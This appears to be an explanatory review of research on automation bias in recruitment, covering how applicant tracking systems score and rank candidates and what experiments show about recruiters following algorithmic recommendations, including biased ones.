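# Automation bias in candidate ranking: why recruiters follow ranked lists they say they distrust

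## How ranked lists reach recruiters, and what counts as automation bias

Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, and so repeating its errors. Researchers first studied it in aviation and healthcare, and more recently they have begun to look for it in hiring. Many employers now collect job applications through an applicant tracking system, software that often also scores, filters and sorts them. A recruiter then opens a list of candidates ranked by the software's scores and picks a shortlist of a few to interview or review more closely. Vendors and employers usually describe the software as a decision aid, a tool that informs a human decision but does not make it.

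How well that description fits depends on how far recruiters follow the list, and the evidence is mixed. Participants complied strongly in some experiments, but in the largest one with professionals they mostly made their own decisions. People also sometimes follow software they say they distrust. Distrust here means trusting the software less than a human expert, so someone who distrusts it may still think fairly well of it.

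### From 200 applications to a shortlist

Employers rank applicants because they receive so many of them. In *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, Fuller, Raman and colleagues reported that the average corporate posting drew 250 applications by the end of the 2010s, up from almost 120 early in the decade. Companies typically interviewed four to six of the applicants. More than 90% of the employers surveyed in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany used software for the initial filtering or ranking.

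A vacancy for a payroll clerk might draw 200 applications (the steps described here are real, but the counts are illustrative). The form opens with yes/no questions about the right to work and required qualifications. Thirty applicants give the wrong answer to one of these "kill questions", and the system drops them at once, without anyone reading their applications. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, came across such questions when it talked to employers about automated hiring. In its *Key findings*, the ICO classes them as the enforcement of a fixed rule rather than a decision, because the software weighs nothing about the applicant.

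According to Fuller and colleagues, most systems also screen on proxies such as a college degree, and most exclude people who don't meet criteria such as unbroken full-time employment. About 88% of employers agreed that their process loses qualified high-skills candidates who don't match the job description exactly. Fuller told the employment news outlet WorkingNation that many nearly qualified people drop out "having never been assessed by a human being".

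The remaining 170 applications enter the pipeline that Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, divide into five stages: parsing, representation, scoring, short-listing and the final human decision. Parsing turns a free-form résumé into structured information such as employers, job titles and dates. It remains difficult because people lay out and phrase their résumés in so many ways. The software then converts the résumé and the job description into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and compares the two. A common measure is cosine similarity:

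cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

For word counts, cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when the texts share no words. In the simplest version, each number in a vector records whether a word occurs. Suppose a job description asks for payroll, Excel and pensions, which gives (1, 1, 1). A résumé that mentions payroll and Excel becomes (1, 1, 0) and scores 0.82. A résumé that mentions Excel and "wage accounting" becomes (0, 1, 0) and scores 0.58, although the second candidate may have done exactly the same work as the first.

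Newer systems use embeddings, which are vectors a model has learned so that phrases with similar meanings lie close together, or they ask a large language model for a recommendation. These methods can catch synonyms, but they are harder to interpret. Punzi and colleagues note that keyword overlap is comparatively transparent, whereas a recruiter has little chance of working out why an embedding put one applicant above another. Some scores also measure something other than fit with the job description. In its audits of hiring-software makers for *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), the ICO found screening tools that predicted a candidate's interest in the vacancy from earlier interactions with recruiters, and others that predicted the chance of success in the selection process.

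Recruitment systems produce a ranked list by sorting candidates by score. The method comes from document search, where the system puts the results most likely to be relevant at the top, as Fabris, Rus and colleagues explain in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, cautions that scoring each candidate separately takes little computation but produces scores that are poorly calibrated across candidates, so a gap between 81 and 79 may mean very little. It also cautions that assessing a candidate is a stronger claim than ranking one. Even if all 170 people on a list are unsuitable, one of them will be ranked first.

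What the recruiter sees next varies by product. Crosschq's screening tool lists applicants in a table, each with a match score shown as a five-star rating, and sorts them from highest to lowest by default. The recruiter can hover over an applicant to see the numerical score and its breakdown, but has to click on the name to open the résumé. Greenhouse's software has the hiring team choose criteria and weights before any results appear, then sorts applicants into categories such as Strong, Good, Partial and Limited. Résumés that it cannot analyse go into a separate category, "Needs manual review".

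In Workday's HiredScore software, recruiters click a check mark to advance a candidate or an x to reject one, and they can apply either to many candidates at once. Workday's *Reference* (2024), a feature list for the same product, also includes a "Candidate Fast Lane" that automatically moves top-rated applicants to the hiring manager's review. If an employer turns it on, recruiters no longer review those applicants first. Greenhouse says its matching feature does not advance or reject anyone by itself.

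The best description of which candidates hiring managers look at comes from *Recruitment rewired*, a 2026 report by the ICO. The regulator gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Employers generally said that hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose candidates by hand. Yet the report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In its case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone, but starts with the greens, may read some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The employers took part voluntarily, the exercise was not an audit, and the ICO gives no rates, so the report shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

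In the payroll vacancy, a recruiter following this pattern reads the top 40 résumés, glances at the next 30 and rejects the last 100 in bulk. The system records a human action on all 170 applications, although the recruiter read only 40 of the résumés. Greenhouse offers employers sample wording to tell candidates that recruiters and hiring managers "review all output" and make the final decision on each application. Whether this is true of a given vacancy depends on how the recruiter handled the bottom of the list, which the software's design does not determine.

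### Automation bias and its neighbours

*Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) uses the usual formal definition of automation bias, taken from Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues serve as a shortcut that replaces careful searching and thinking. The definition includes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Suppose a payroll job requires a certificate, and the top-ranked applicant's certificate expired two years ago. The software does not check expiry dates, and the recruiter, relying on the high score, advances the applicant. In a commission error, a person acts on output that is wrong. For example, the parser misses eight years of payroll experience in a résumé with an odd layout, and the recruiter rejects the applicant because of the resulting low score. This is a commission error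 even if the recruiter never opened the résumé, since the correct information was one click away.

Several other tendencies, including position bias, produce behaviour that looks like automation bias. Position bias means choosing items near the top of a list more often than their merit explains, regardless of who or what ordered it. A recruiter who works down an alphabetical list and stops after five good candidates shows position bias without deferring to a machine. Ranked lists put the candidates the system scores highest at the top, where position bias also favours them, so the two biases are hard to separate at work. An experimenter can separate them by shuffling the order, or by keeping the order and changing what people believe about its origin. Position bias is well known from web search, but measuring its size among people choosing candidates takes experiments on list position. Fabris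 and colleagues cite earlier work in which recruiters went further down their lists than ordinary searchers do.

Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation concern the adviser's identity. Aversion means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, or less than equally good advice from a person would get. Earlier work cited by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach found that people relied less on algorithms after seeing them err. Appreciation means giving the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than from a person. To detect either, a researcher gives all the recruiters the same advice but tells half that software recommended the payroll applicant and the other half that a senior colleague did. Appreciation is not automation bias, because a recruiter may weigh software more heavily than a colleague and still check both with care.

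Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it agrees with one's own preferences or stereotypes. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach describe a study in which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no general automation bias among participants. However, participants were more likely to follow a negative algorithmic rating when it concerned someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. In hiring, a recruiter with a low opinion of foreign qualifications might accept every low score given to a foreign graduate and question the low scores of everyone else. This recruiter would look moderately independent on average, but the human check would fail for the candidates whom a biased ranking would hurt. The average rate at which recruiters override the software is therefore weak evidence that human review protects those candidates.

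### Trust and reliance

Stated trust is how trustworthy people say an adviser is when asked, as in a questionnaire. Reliance is how much advice changes their choices, compared with choices made without it. Reliance can only be measured by observing behaviour, and there is no reason to expect it to correlate closely with stated trust.

Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), the standard theoretical treatment, explains why people may rely on a system they distrust. It defines trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Trust shapes the intention to rely on a system, but whether people act on that intention also depends on factors such as workload, time pressure, the effort of using the system and confidence in their own ability. A recruiter with 170 applications and one afternoon may lean on a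 list that she rates below a colleague's judgement because no colleague has offered to read them all. People may also have other reasons for following a system they don't trust.

Parasuraman and Riley's older terms classify reliance on automation by whether it serves the task. Use is the voluntary decision to employ automation, misuse is over-reliance on it, and disuse is neglecting it even when relying on it would improve the result. A recruiter who rejects candidates in bulk on a faulty score misuses the software. An example of disuse is a recruiter whose general dislike of software leads them to ignore an accurate warning that a candidate lacks a legally required licence. Both misuse and disuse describe what a recruiter does, whatever the recruiter would say about trust in a survey.

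When recruiters give numerical ratings, researchers can measure reliance as the weight of advice, which is the change in a person's rating divided by the difference between the first rating and the advice. A recruiter who rates an applicant at 60, sees a software score of 80 and moves to 70 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Researchers must collect the first rating before showing the advice, and asking for it may make people more careful than they would be at work.

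### Why agreement with a list proves nothing by itself

Suppose recruiters make 100 choices, each between two candidates, and pick the one the software ranked higher 80 times. Calling this 80% compliance would overstate the ranking's effect, because the software's rankings and the recruiters' choices are based on the same résumés and many of the same criteria. If a comparable group of recruiters saw the same pairs without a ranking and picked the software's higher-ranked candidate 70 times, the list raised agreement by at most 10 percentage points. Part of that increase may come from position bias if the higher-ranked candidate always appeared first. The increase is also a net figure, so if some recruiters moved towards the higher-ranked candidate and others moved away, more than ten individual choices changed.

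Ten points of reliance may be good or bad. Over-reliance means following wrong advice when one would have chosen correctly without it, so it can occur only when the software is wrong. Suppose the software is right about the better candidate in 80 of the 100 pairs and wrong in 20. The same 80% agreement is then consistent with two quite different outcomes.

| | No list | With list, outcome A | With list, outcome B |
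|---|---|---|---|
| Choices matching the software where it is right (80 pairs) | 64 | 74 | 68 |
| Choices matching the software where it is wrong (20 pairs) | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| All matching choices | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Better candidate chosen | 78 | 88 | 76 |

In outcome A, recruiters took the software's advice only where it helped, and their accuracy rose from 78 to 88. In outcome B, recruiters made six more wrong choices by following the software. They did worse than either they or the software would have done alone. Researchers cannot distinguish the two outcomes by measuring how often recruiters agree with the software. Nor can they do so with a comparison group, unless they also know which pairs the software got wrong.

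In a laboratory, experimenters know which recommendations are wrong because they can plant the errors. Real hiring has no such record, and a recruiter's disagreement with the software does not show which of them is mistaken. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, for example, reports a comparison that found limited agreement between GPT-4's ratings and recruiters' ratings of real résumés. *Better Together* (2025) checked recruiters' choices against a later result. It compared recruiters who saw a report from an AI-run interview with recruiters who saw only résumés, and measured how many of each group's picks passed a blind final interview. This design has a comparison group and an outside standard, but the standard covers only applicants who reached the final interview, which excludes a good applicant at rank 140 whose application nobody opened.

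## Whom people say they trust, and what changes when the answer is unclear

Recruiters tend to favour a colleague's opinion over a software score when they have to weigh the two. In *Recruiters prefer expert recommendations over digital hiring algorithm*, Oberst, De Quintana and colleagues (2021) asked 135 recruitment professionals to make 20 hypothetical choices each about hiring a pharmacologist. The options differed in several respects at once, so the researchers could infer how much of one thing participants would give up for another (a choice-based conjoint design). Participants accepted a lower algorithm score if the co-worker's recommendation was at its maximum. Neither the candidate's sex nor the participant's made a difference.

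This preference for the colleague is weaker than a rejection of the software. A recruiter who accepts a lower score in return for a glowing recommendation may still care about the score. The choices also had no consequences, as Oberst and colleagues acknowledge. And the scenario supplied a co-worker's opinion, which recruiters with a long list of applicants usually lack.

People also prefer humans to make hiring decisions when they could delegate them entirely to an algorithm. Kübler and co-authors (2022) ran an online experiment in which some participants worked on tasks and others played managers who hired them. Workers more often chose a manager than an algorithm to decide between them and a rival, and managers preferred making the decision to delegating it. However, delegating a decision is a bigger step than taking advice, and a manager who refuses to delegate may still follow a recommendation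 closely.

### What recruiters say in interviews and surveys

Interviews give a more varied picture. For *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice* (2021), Li, Lassiter and colleagues interviewed 15 recruiters and human resources professionals, most of them in North America, between June and September 2020. They asked participants to describe the features of the AI software they knew best and explain what they did with its results.

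Some of those who used software to search for candidates had specific complaints. One recruiter said there was "a lot of junk data out there". Another, who hired programmers, found that people near the top of her results had listed Python but had never focused on it. She re-sorted the results and wrote her own search queries to get around the AI. A third stopped using his search tool because he could do the same work himself with a little more time. But a fourth liked his so much that he paid for it when his employer wouldn't.

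Participants who used software to assess applicants described relying on it more heavily. A manager with 41 completed tests valued the predicted score most because it gave him "an order in which to prioritize candidates". He set a cut-off that kept the time savings, but also compared scores with his own evaluations and said that a large gap would be a problem. An analyst at another employer said that candidates in the bottom tier were rarely reviewed. In these accounts, the people who distrusted the software mostly worked around it, so the accounts alone do not establish that recruiters follow lists they distrust.

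*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) describes a different gap. It draws on interviews conducted between September and December 2025 with 22 US recruiters, all of whom had used generative AI in hiring. The interviewers asked the recruiters about their sense of agency and had them reconstruct their most recent hire, which was meant to get past general opinions. The recruiters overwhelmingly said that they alone controlled their hiring decisions. One said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?"

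Their descriptions of their work were harder to reconcile with this. One recruiter called her AI screening tool "basically like a filter" and said she didn't need to double-check whom it filtered out, because she trusted it. Another said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of applicants whom an AI agent had approved. She still felt in control, since she was responsible for the outcome and the bot did only what she told it. A third pasted AI interview summaries into candidates' files for the hiring manager and said people very rarely went back to the transcripts.

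These recruiters claimed more control than they exercised, but several did trust the software. Much of the distrust Surati and colleagues recorded was directed at applicants, whom recruiters suspected of using AI to copy the job description into their résumés. A perfect match had therefore become a "yellow flag", and some recruiters fell back on gut feeling and cultural fit. High scores could sway these recruiters less, but the large number of AI-written applications also gives recruiters more reason to use a filter.

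The sample limits how widely these findings apply. The researchers wrote to 560 people through LinkedIn and interviewed 19 of them, plus three found by other routes. They excluded anyone who had not used generative AI, so recruiters who refuse to use it are missing. The interviews also cannot show how often the unchecked output was wrong.

For *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between them. Jabarian and Henkel also asked the firm's recruiters to predict how the AI would perform. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, most expected it to do worse than humans, or no better, at recommending, engaging and retaining people. But job offers rose by 12% when the AI conducted the interviews and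 human recruiters still made the decisions.

The forecasts come from one firm and concern an interviewer rather than a ranked list, but they are a reason not to treat doubt as knowledge. A recruiter who says software is worse than a person may be mistaken about the software, in which case following it against her own stated opinion could improve her hiring. Surveys by software vendors need a different kind of caution, because the vendors sell the product they are asking about.

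Outside recruitment, not everyone prefers humans to algorithms. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) found that people divided about equally when given a simple choice between the two in a range of settings. After learning something about the algorithm, a significant number shifted towards it, while a significant number did not change their preference.

### Three meanings of ambiguity

People may follow software they doubt because they turn to algorithms when a situation is ambiguous. Whether this is true depends on what "ambiguous" means, and a payroll vacancy can be ambiguous in at least three ways.

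The answer may be unclear because the task is hard. For example, a recruiter may need to know whether an applicant has ever run payroll for more than 500 employees, when the answer is scattered over six pages of job history. She could find the right answer with enough time. The outcome may also be unpredictable. Nobody can tell reliably from a résumé whether an applicant will be doing good work in two years, however carefully they read it. Finally, two candidates may be nearly equal, in which case the recruiter can understand both applications and still have no strong reason to prefer one.

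Checking the software's output helps most when the task is hard. When outcomes are unpredictable, recruiters have nothing to check the output against at the time, and when candidates are nearly equal, they may gain little from checking. A finding about one of these situations therefore cannot be used as evidence about the others, although people sometimes use general research on advice that way.

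### Hard tasks with a right answer

The best-known evidence that people favour algorithms is in Logg, Minson and Moore's *Algorithm appreciation* (2019). In most of their six experiments, participants made a numerical estimate, received advice and then revised the estimate. Everyone in a given experiment got the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both labels were truthful, because the advice was an average of earlier participants' estimates, and averaging is a simple algorithm. The researchers compared how much weight the two groups gave the advice.

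| Task | Participants | Weight when labelled as algorithm | Weight when labelled as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast a song's chart position | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how attractive, funny and enjoyable someone would find a date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guess a person's weight, with a student sample | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

In the last of these experiments, another 52 students chose which adviser to hear from, and 39 of them picked the algorithm. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result. On average, the researchers expected people to give human advice 14 percentage points more weight than an algorithm's, but participants gave it 11 points less.

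These figures show which adviser participants preferred, but participants could still have relied too little on both. Someone trying to be accurate should generally move their estimate about halfway towards the advice of one randomly chosen person. Participants usually moved less than that even when they thought the advice came from an algorithm.

Recruiters are professionals with their own opinions, and the preference for algorithmic advice was weaker in two further experiments with conditions closer to theirs. In one, with 403 participants, the preference shrank when the alternative was the participant's own estimate instead of another person's. In the other, 70 national security professionals relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. A research summary in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) likewise describes aversion to algorithms as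 often stronger among experts in a field.

None of this shows that people rely more on algorithms when the answer is less clear. In the first weight-guessing experiment, there was no detectable relationship between how difficult participants found the task and how much they used the advice.

Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, directly tested the effect of task difficulty. Across three experiments, about 1,500 online participants estimated how many people were in photographs of crowds. Each participant saw five easy pictures and five hard ones, showing between 15 and 5,000 people. The advice they received was labelled as coming either from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or from the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first two experiments, the advice was always correct.

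In the first experiment, 530 participants gave advice about 11 percentage points more weight on easy pictures when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. On hard pictures, the label's advantage grew by 3.6 points. The second experiment showed all 514 participants both labels. It found no reliable difference on easy pictures, but the algorithm's advantage still grew by 3.8 points on hard ones. The third experiment found almost the same increase.

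The data support the claim that hard tasks make people favour algorithms, but this effect is small compared with how much difficulty made people rely on any advice they had. In the first experiment, people who thought the advice came from a crowd also gave it about 13 points more weight on hard pictures than on easy ones. A recruiter with a pile of résumés that are hard to judge might rely on a colleague who had read them nearly as much as on software.

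The third experiment is the most relevant to automation bias because half of its advice was double the correct number. Participants gave this bad advice less weight than good advice, and they were harsher on the algorithm's mistakes. The reduction was 11 points when the advice came from the crowd and more than 14 when it came from the algorithm. But the difference in weight between good and bad advice roughly vanished on hard pictures, going by the coefficients and coding that Bogert and colleagues report. People seem to have lost the ability to spot bad advice on those pictures, where they were also most inclined to take it.

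These results are inconclusive even for hard tasks. All three experiments used the same type of task, and Bogert and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied less on algorithms as tasks became harder.

### Outcomes that nobody can predict well

When outcomes are unpredictable, the evidence mostly points the other way. The classic demonstration of algorithm aversion is also the general experiment that most resembles hiring. In the first of five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 participants played a business school admissions officer. They read real application data on past students, including test scores, interview quality and work experience, and forecast how each student had ranked against classmates. The measure of success combined grades, classmates' respect, the prestige of the first employer and career progress two years after graduation.

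The researchers had built a statistical model from the same kind of data. Before the main task, one group made 15 forecasts and saw how accurate they were, a second saw how accurate the model was, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

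Participants who had watched the model work were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. The other studies, with between 206 and 1,036 participants each, repeated the result and extended it to forecasts of airline traffic and to choices between the model and another person. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

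These experiments show aversion to algorithms after people see errors, but many later writers cite them as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg and colleagues point out that the control groups, which had seen no performance, chose the model more often than the human. The experiments also do not show that unpredictability itself causes the aversion, because the researchers varied what participants had seen, not how predictable the students were.

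*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine studies with 4,820 participants, in which people became less likely to use even the best possible algorithm as outcomes became harder to predict. Dietvorst and Bharti attribute this to diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one bothers people much more than the difference between a bad forecast and a somewhat worse one.

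A made-up example shows how this can lead someone to prefer a less accurate forecaster. Suppose the displeasure a forecast causes is the square root of its error:

displeasure = √error

Suppose a human forecaster is exactly right half the time and off by 16 points the other half, for an average error of 8, while an algorithm is always off by 7. The algorithm is more accurate on average. But if a person's displeasure is the square root of the error, the algorithm causes a displeasure of √7, or about 2.6, every time. The human causes 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages 2, so this person picks the human. In a more predictable field, where the algorithm was always off by only 1, the same person would pick the algorithm.

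Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes the finding as a willingness to take risks, with people accepting a higher chance of very bad forecasts in return for a higher chance of very good ones. A recruiter might reason the same way about an unusual candidate whom the software ranks in the middle, hoping that person is exceptional. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People’s Preferences for Predictions*, develops the same idea for lay people's judgements of numerical predictions and argues that they care more about being right than about keeping the expected error small.

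People may even reject an algorithm that they believe is better. Chicago Booth reports another study by Dietvorst in which participants stuck with human forecasting even though they expected the algorithm to do better. They had learned that it usually fell short of their performance goal, and they compared it with that goal when they should have compared it with their own performance. Recruiters who follow software they distrust do the opposite, so people's stated trust can either overstate or understate how much they rely on an algorithm.

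### Candidates who are nearly equal

None of these advice experiments tests a near-tie. Participants estimated or forecast a quantity, and a better estimate always existed. Recruiters often have to choose between two acceptable people for one remaining interview slot. The experiments can still help here, because giving advice even a little weight can decide a close choice without changing a clear one.

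Suppose the payroll recruiter rates two applicants at 70 and 69, while the software rates them at 60 and 80. She distrusts the software and gives its advice a weight of only 0.1, far below the averages in the table above. Her revised ratings are 69 and 70.1, so her choice flips. If her first ratings had been 70 and 50, the same weight would have produced 69 and 53, and her choice would have stayed the same. An observer who counted only her close choices would think she followed the software, even though she gave its advice little weight.

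Letting the score decide a single near-tie may do the employer little harm, since either candidate would be suitable, but the harm to candidates grows with repetition. If a score leans slightly against people with foreign qualifications, a recruiter who uses it only to break ties will break most of those ties against them. Recruiters' low stated trust in the score offers little protection, because they don't need to trust it much to use it as a tiebreaker. To find out how recruiters behave in near-ties, researchers have to give them closely matched candidates and vary the recommendation.

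### Whether counting carries over to judging people

Counting a crowd differs from judging an applicant in several ways, and these differences don't all affect reliance on algorithms in the same way. Most obviously, counting the people in a photograph has a correct answer, while recruiters who have all the facts can still disagree about who is the better payroll clerk. Castelo and colleagues' 2019 work on task-dependent aversion is the usual reference on this point. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) cites it for the finding that subjective or emotional tasks contribute to aversion. Bogert and colleagues themselves suspect that people may be less comfortable relying on algorithms for tasks that need subjective judgement.

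The dating experiment doesn't fit this view well, since attraction is highly subjective and participants still preferred the algorithm's advice. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* cites a possible explanation from Castelo and colleagues, that Logg's participants were deciding for other people, whereas studies that found aversion had people decide for themselves. If that is right, recruiters fall somewhere in between, because they choose for an employer but may answer for the choice and sometimes have to work with the person they pick. The explanation also doesn't fit every study. The business school participants were judging other people too, and seeing the model's errors changed their minds.

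Recruiters rarely see such errors as clearly. In the admissions experiment, participants learned each student's true result almost immediately. An employer may discover after a year that a highly ranked hire was a mistake, but it almost never learns how a rejected applicant would have done. The programmer recruiter who re-sorted her search results was an exception, because she could see from the résumés that the matches were poor, and she stopped relying on them. A recruiter who doesn't open low-scoring applications won't see such errors, so she can remain confident in the software even if it wrongly rejects many candidates.

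The studies also used different human advisers, an anonymous crowd in the counting experiments and a co-worker in the study by Oberst and colleagues. A co-worker may know the team, the manager and what went wrong with the last hire. Logg and colleagues note that comparisons between an algorithm and a human expert are hard to interpret because there is no clear standard for how much weight a single expert deserves. Recruiters who prefer the co-worker might therefore be making a sensible choice. Calling that preference algorithm aversion in the strict sense would require knowing that the two advisers were equally accurate.

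Recruiters may also know things that the software doesn't, such as that the hiring manager needs someone who can start on Monday. A good decision-maker would rely on the score less when she has such information. The literature summary in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues, which found that decision-makers with private information weigh AI advice naively. The summary also reports that people are averse to AI advice in some settings and appreciate it in others, with no general rule.

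The content of the advice also matters. A counting algorithm can make mistakes, but there is no reason for them to affect some groups of people more than others. In the University of Georgia's *People may trust computers more than advice from humans*, Schecter, who co-wrote the counting study, contrasts counting with uses such as screening job candidates, which may involve biases that a simple count lacks. The counting experiments are good evidence that a label and a difficult task can change how much people rely on advice, but they don't show whether a recruiter would notice that the advice was unfair.

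## Resume-screening experiments with an algorithmic recommendation

Other experiments test people's reliance on software with job candidates instead of crowds and songs. Participants read about a few candidates, see which ones an algorithm favours, and choose among them.

The results conflict. French recruiters often ranked a weaker candidate first when software recommended that candidate, and Americans choosing among equally good candidates followed biased software very closely. But in the largest experiment with professionals, participants agreed with the software only slightly more often than chance, although following it would have earned them more money.

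### A weaker candidate with the software's backing

*Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* (Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, 2022) provides the best evidence that recruiters follow recommendations from software even though they trust it less than a person. The 694 participants were people in France who screened applications at work. About half had done so for at least three years, and 63% had never used software that gives recommendations.

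Participants read a job description for a human resources manager and short versions of two candidates' résumés. One candidate fitted the description exactly, and the other was plausible but less suitable in experience, education, languages and managerial skills. The researchers varied the order of the résumés, so position bias cannot explain the results.

Each participant belonged to one of five groups. A control group received no advice. Two groups read the opinion of a human expert, the head of a recruitment agency that the company had used several times. The expert backed the suitable candidate in one group and the unsuitable candidate in the other. The last two groups were split the same way, but their recommendations came from HR Predict, a fictional start-up's software that ranked candidates by how well they matched the job. Participants chose the better candidate and scored both on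 a ten-point scale. Those who received advice also rated its trustworthiness on a nine-point scale.

On average, participants trusted the expert 0.44 points more than the software. Yet 55.4% ranked the unsuitable candidate first when the software recommended that candidate, compared with 40% when the expert did and 35.8% in the control group. Wrong advice therefore increased wrong choices by about 20 percentage points when it came from the software and about four when it came from the expert.

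The scores show a similar pattern. The table gives the suitable candidate's average lead over the unsuitable one, calculated from the regression results. A negative number means the unsuitable candidate scored higher.

| Source of advice | Advice was right | Advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Software | 0.63 | −0.20 |

The lead in the control group was 0.54. Of the four kinds of advice, only the software's wrong advice produced a significantly different lead. The software's correct advice added less than a tenth of a point, which could easily be chance. The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit, but if correct advice doesn't help, recruiters would do worse with such software than without it, however rarely it made mistakes.

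The participants' distrust was mild, although this looks like people following advice they distrust. Their trust in the software averaged about 6.6 out of 9 when it was right and 6.5 when it was wrong. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux write that recruiters considered the wrong advice unreliable, but a drop of a tenth of a point suggests that many did not notice a problem. The participants who followed the software mostly thought fairly well of it.

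No participant compared the two advisers. Trust in the adviser was higher among people who heard from the expert than among people who saw the software, but no individual recruiter said she trusted the expert more and then sided with the software against him.

The advice also differed in form. Participants read the expert's opinion as excerpts from phone conversations, whereas the software ranked candidates by a matching rate. A matching rate may look more precise than spoken remarks, and remarks may include reasons that a recruiter can check against a résumé, so the format could account for some of the software's influence.

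The gap between the advisers is also less certain than it looks from the percentages. Changing the advice from right to wrong lowered the suitable candidate's score by 0.83 points when the advice came from the software and by 0.44 when it came from the expert. The regression did not establish that these two effects differ, although the difference in first choices between the two groups that received wrong advice was statistically significant.

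Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux do not claim to have proved automation bias. They point out that more than a third of the control group chose the unsuitable candidate without any advice, so they can't attribute every such choice to the software. Participants may also have assumed that the software had picked up something they had missed. A recruiter who reads both résumés carefully, finds them close and then defers to the software has still done her own checking, even if she chooses the wrong candidate.

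They also looked for traits that predicted who would follow the software's wrong advice. Trust in that advice was not a reliable predictor. Conscientious people followed the advice less, and people who rated their own judgement above the software's followed it more. More experienced recruiters also seemed more likely to follow it, though that result was borderline. These findings need repeating before anyone relies on them, because the analysis was exploratory and the paper reports its sample size inconsistently, with 156 participants in the text but 287 observations in the table.

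### Choosing three of five

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), American participants followed software even more closely, but they faced a different kind of choice. The researchers recruited 575 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and used data from 528. They were not professional recruiters, although many had some experience of hiring or managing people.

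In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Of the four qualified candidates, two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth candidate was unqualified and served as an attention check. All the candidates were men, and the résumés signalled race through names and memberships of student and ethnic associations. Earlier raters had judged the qualified candidates' work histories to be of similar quality.

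Participants did the first round without AI. In the other three, a green tick or a red cross next to each résumé showed whether an AI recommended that candidate. One round had neutral recommendations, with one tick for each racial group. In another, the AI gave ticks to both candidates from one group and none to the other. The remaining round had a moderate bias, based on earlier tests in which Wilson and colleagues used three embedding models to rank thousands of résumés by cosine similarity to job descriptions. The models usually favoured white names in the top 10%. Wilson and colleagues also reversed this bias to see whether people would follow it in the other direction.

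The table shows the estimated chance that a participant chose more white than non-white candidates. The high-status jobs included construction manager and nurse practitioner, and the low-status jobs included housekeeper and usher.

| AI recommendation | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% | 70% |
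| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Both white candidates, no others | 90% | 85% |
| Both non-white candidates, no others | 9% | 14% |

The 90% in the table is the chance that white candidates got two of the three places, not the share of places that went to them. Each group had only two qualified candidates, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two from one group and one from the other.

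In a group of 100 participants filling 300 interview places for high-status jobs, 49 would give white candidates two places without AI and 51 would give them one, for a total of 149. When the AI recommends both white candidates, 90 would give them two places and ten would give them one, for a total of 190. White candidates' share of places therefore rises from about 50% to 63%, while a qualified non-white applicant's chance of an interview falls from about 75% to 55%. This loss is serious, but smaller than one might infer from the jump from 49% to 90% in participants choosing both white candidates.

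The task made the recommendations easy to follow. Participants had three places to fill, so someone who accepted both recommendations could still choose one candidate. The candidates were equally good, so following the AI didn't mean giving up a better one. The instructions described the study as research into which AI tools behave most like people and whether those tools make hiring more efficient. This gave participants little reason to be suspicious.

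Since the candidates were equal, no single choice was a mistake, so the experiment measures reliance, not over-reliance. A participant who sees only a few rounds may not notice that the same group is repeatedly passed over.

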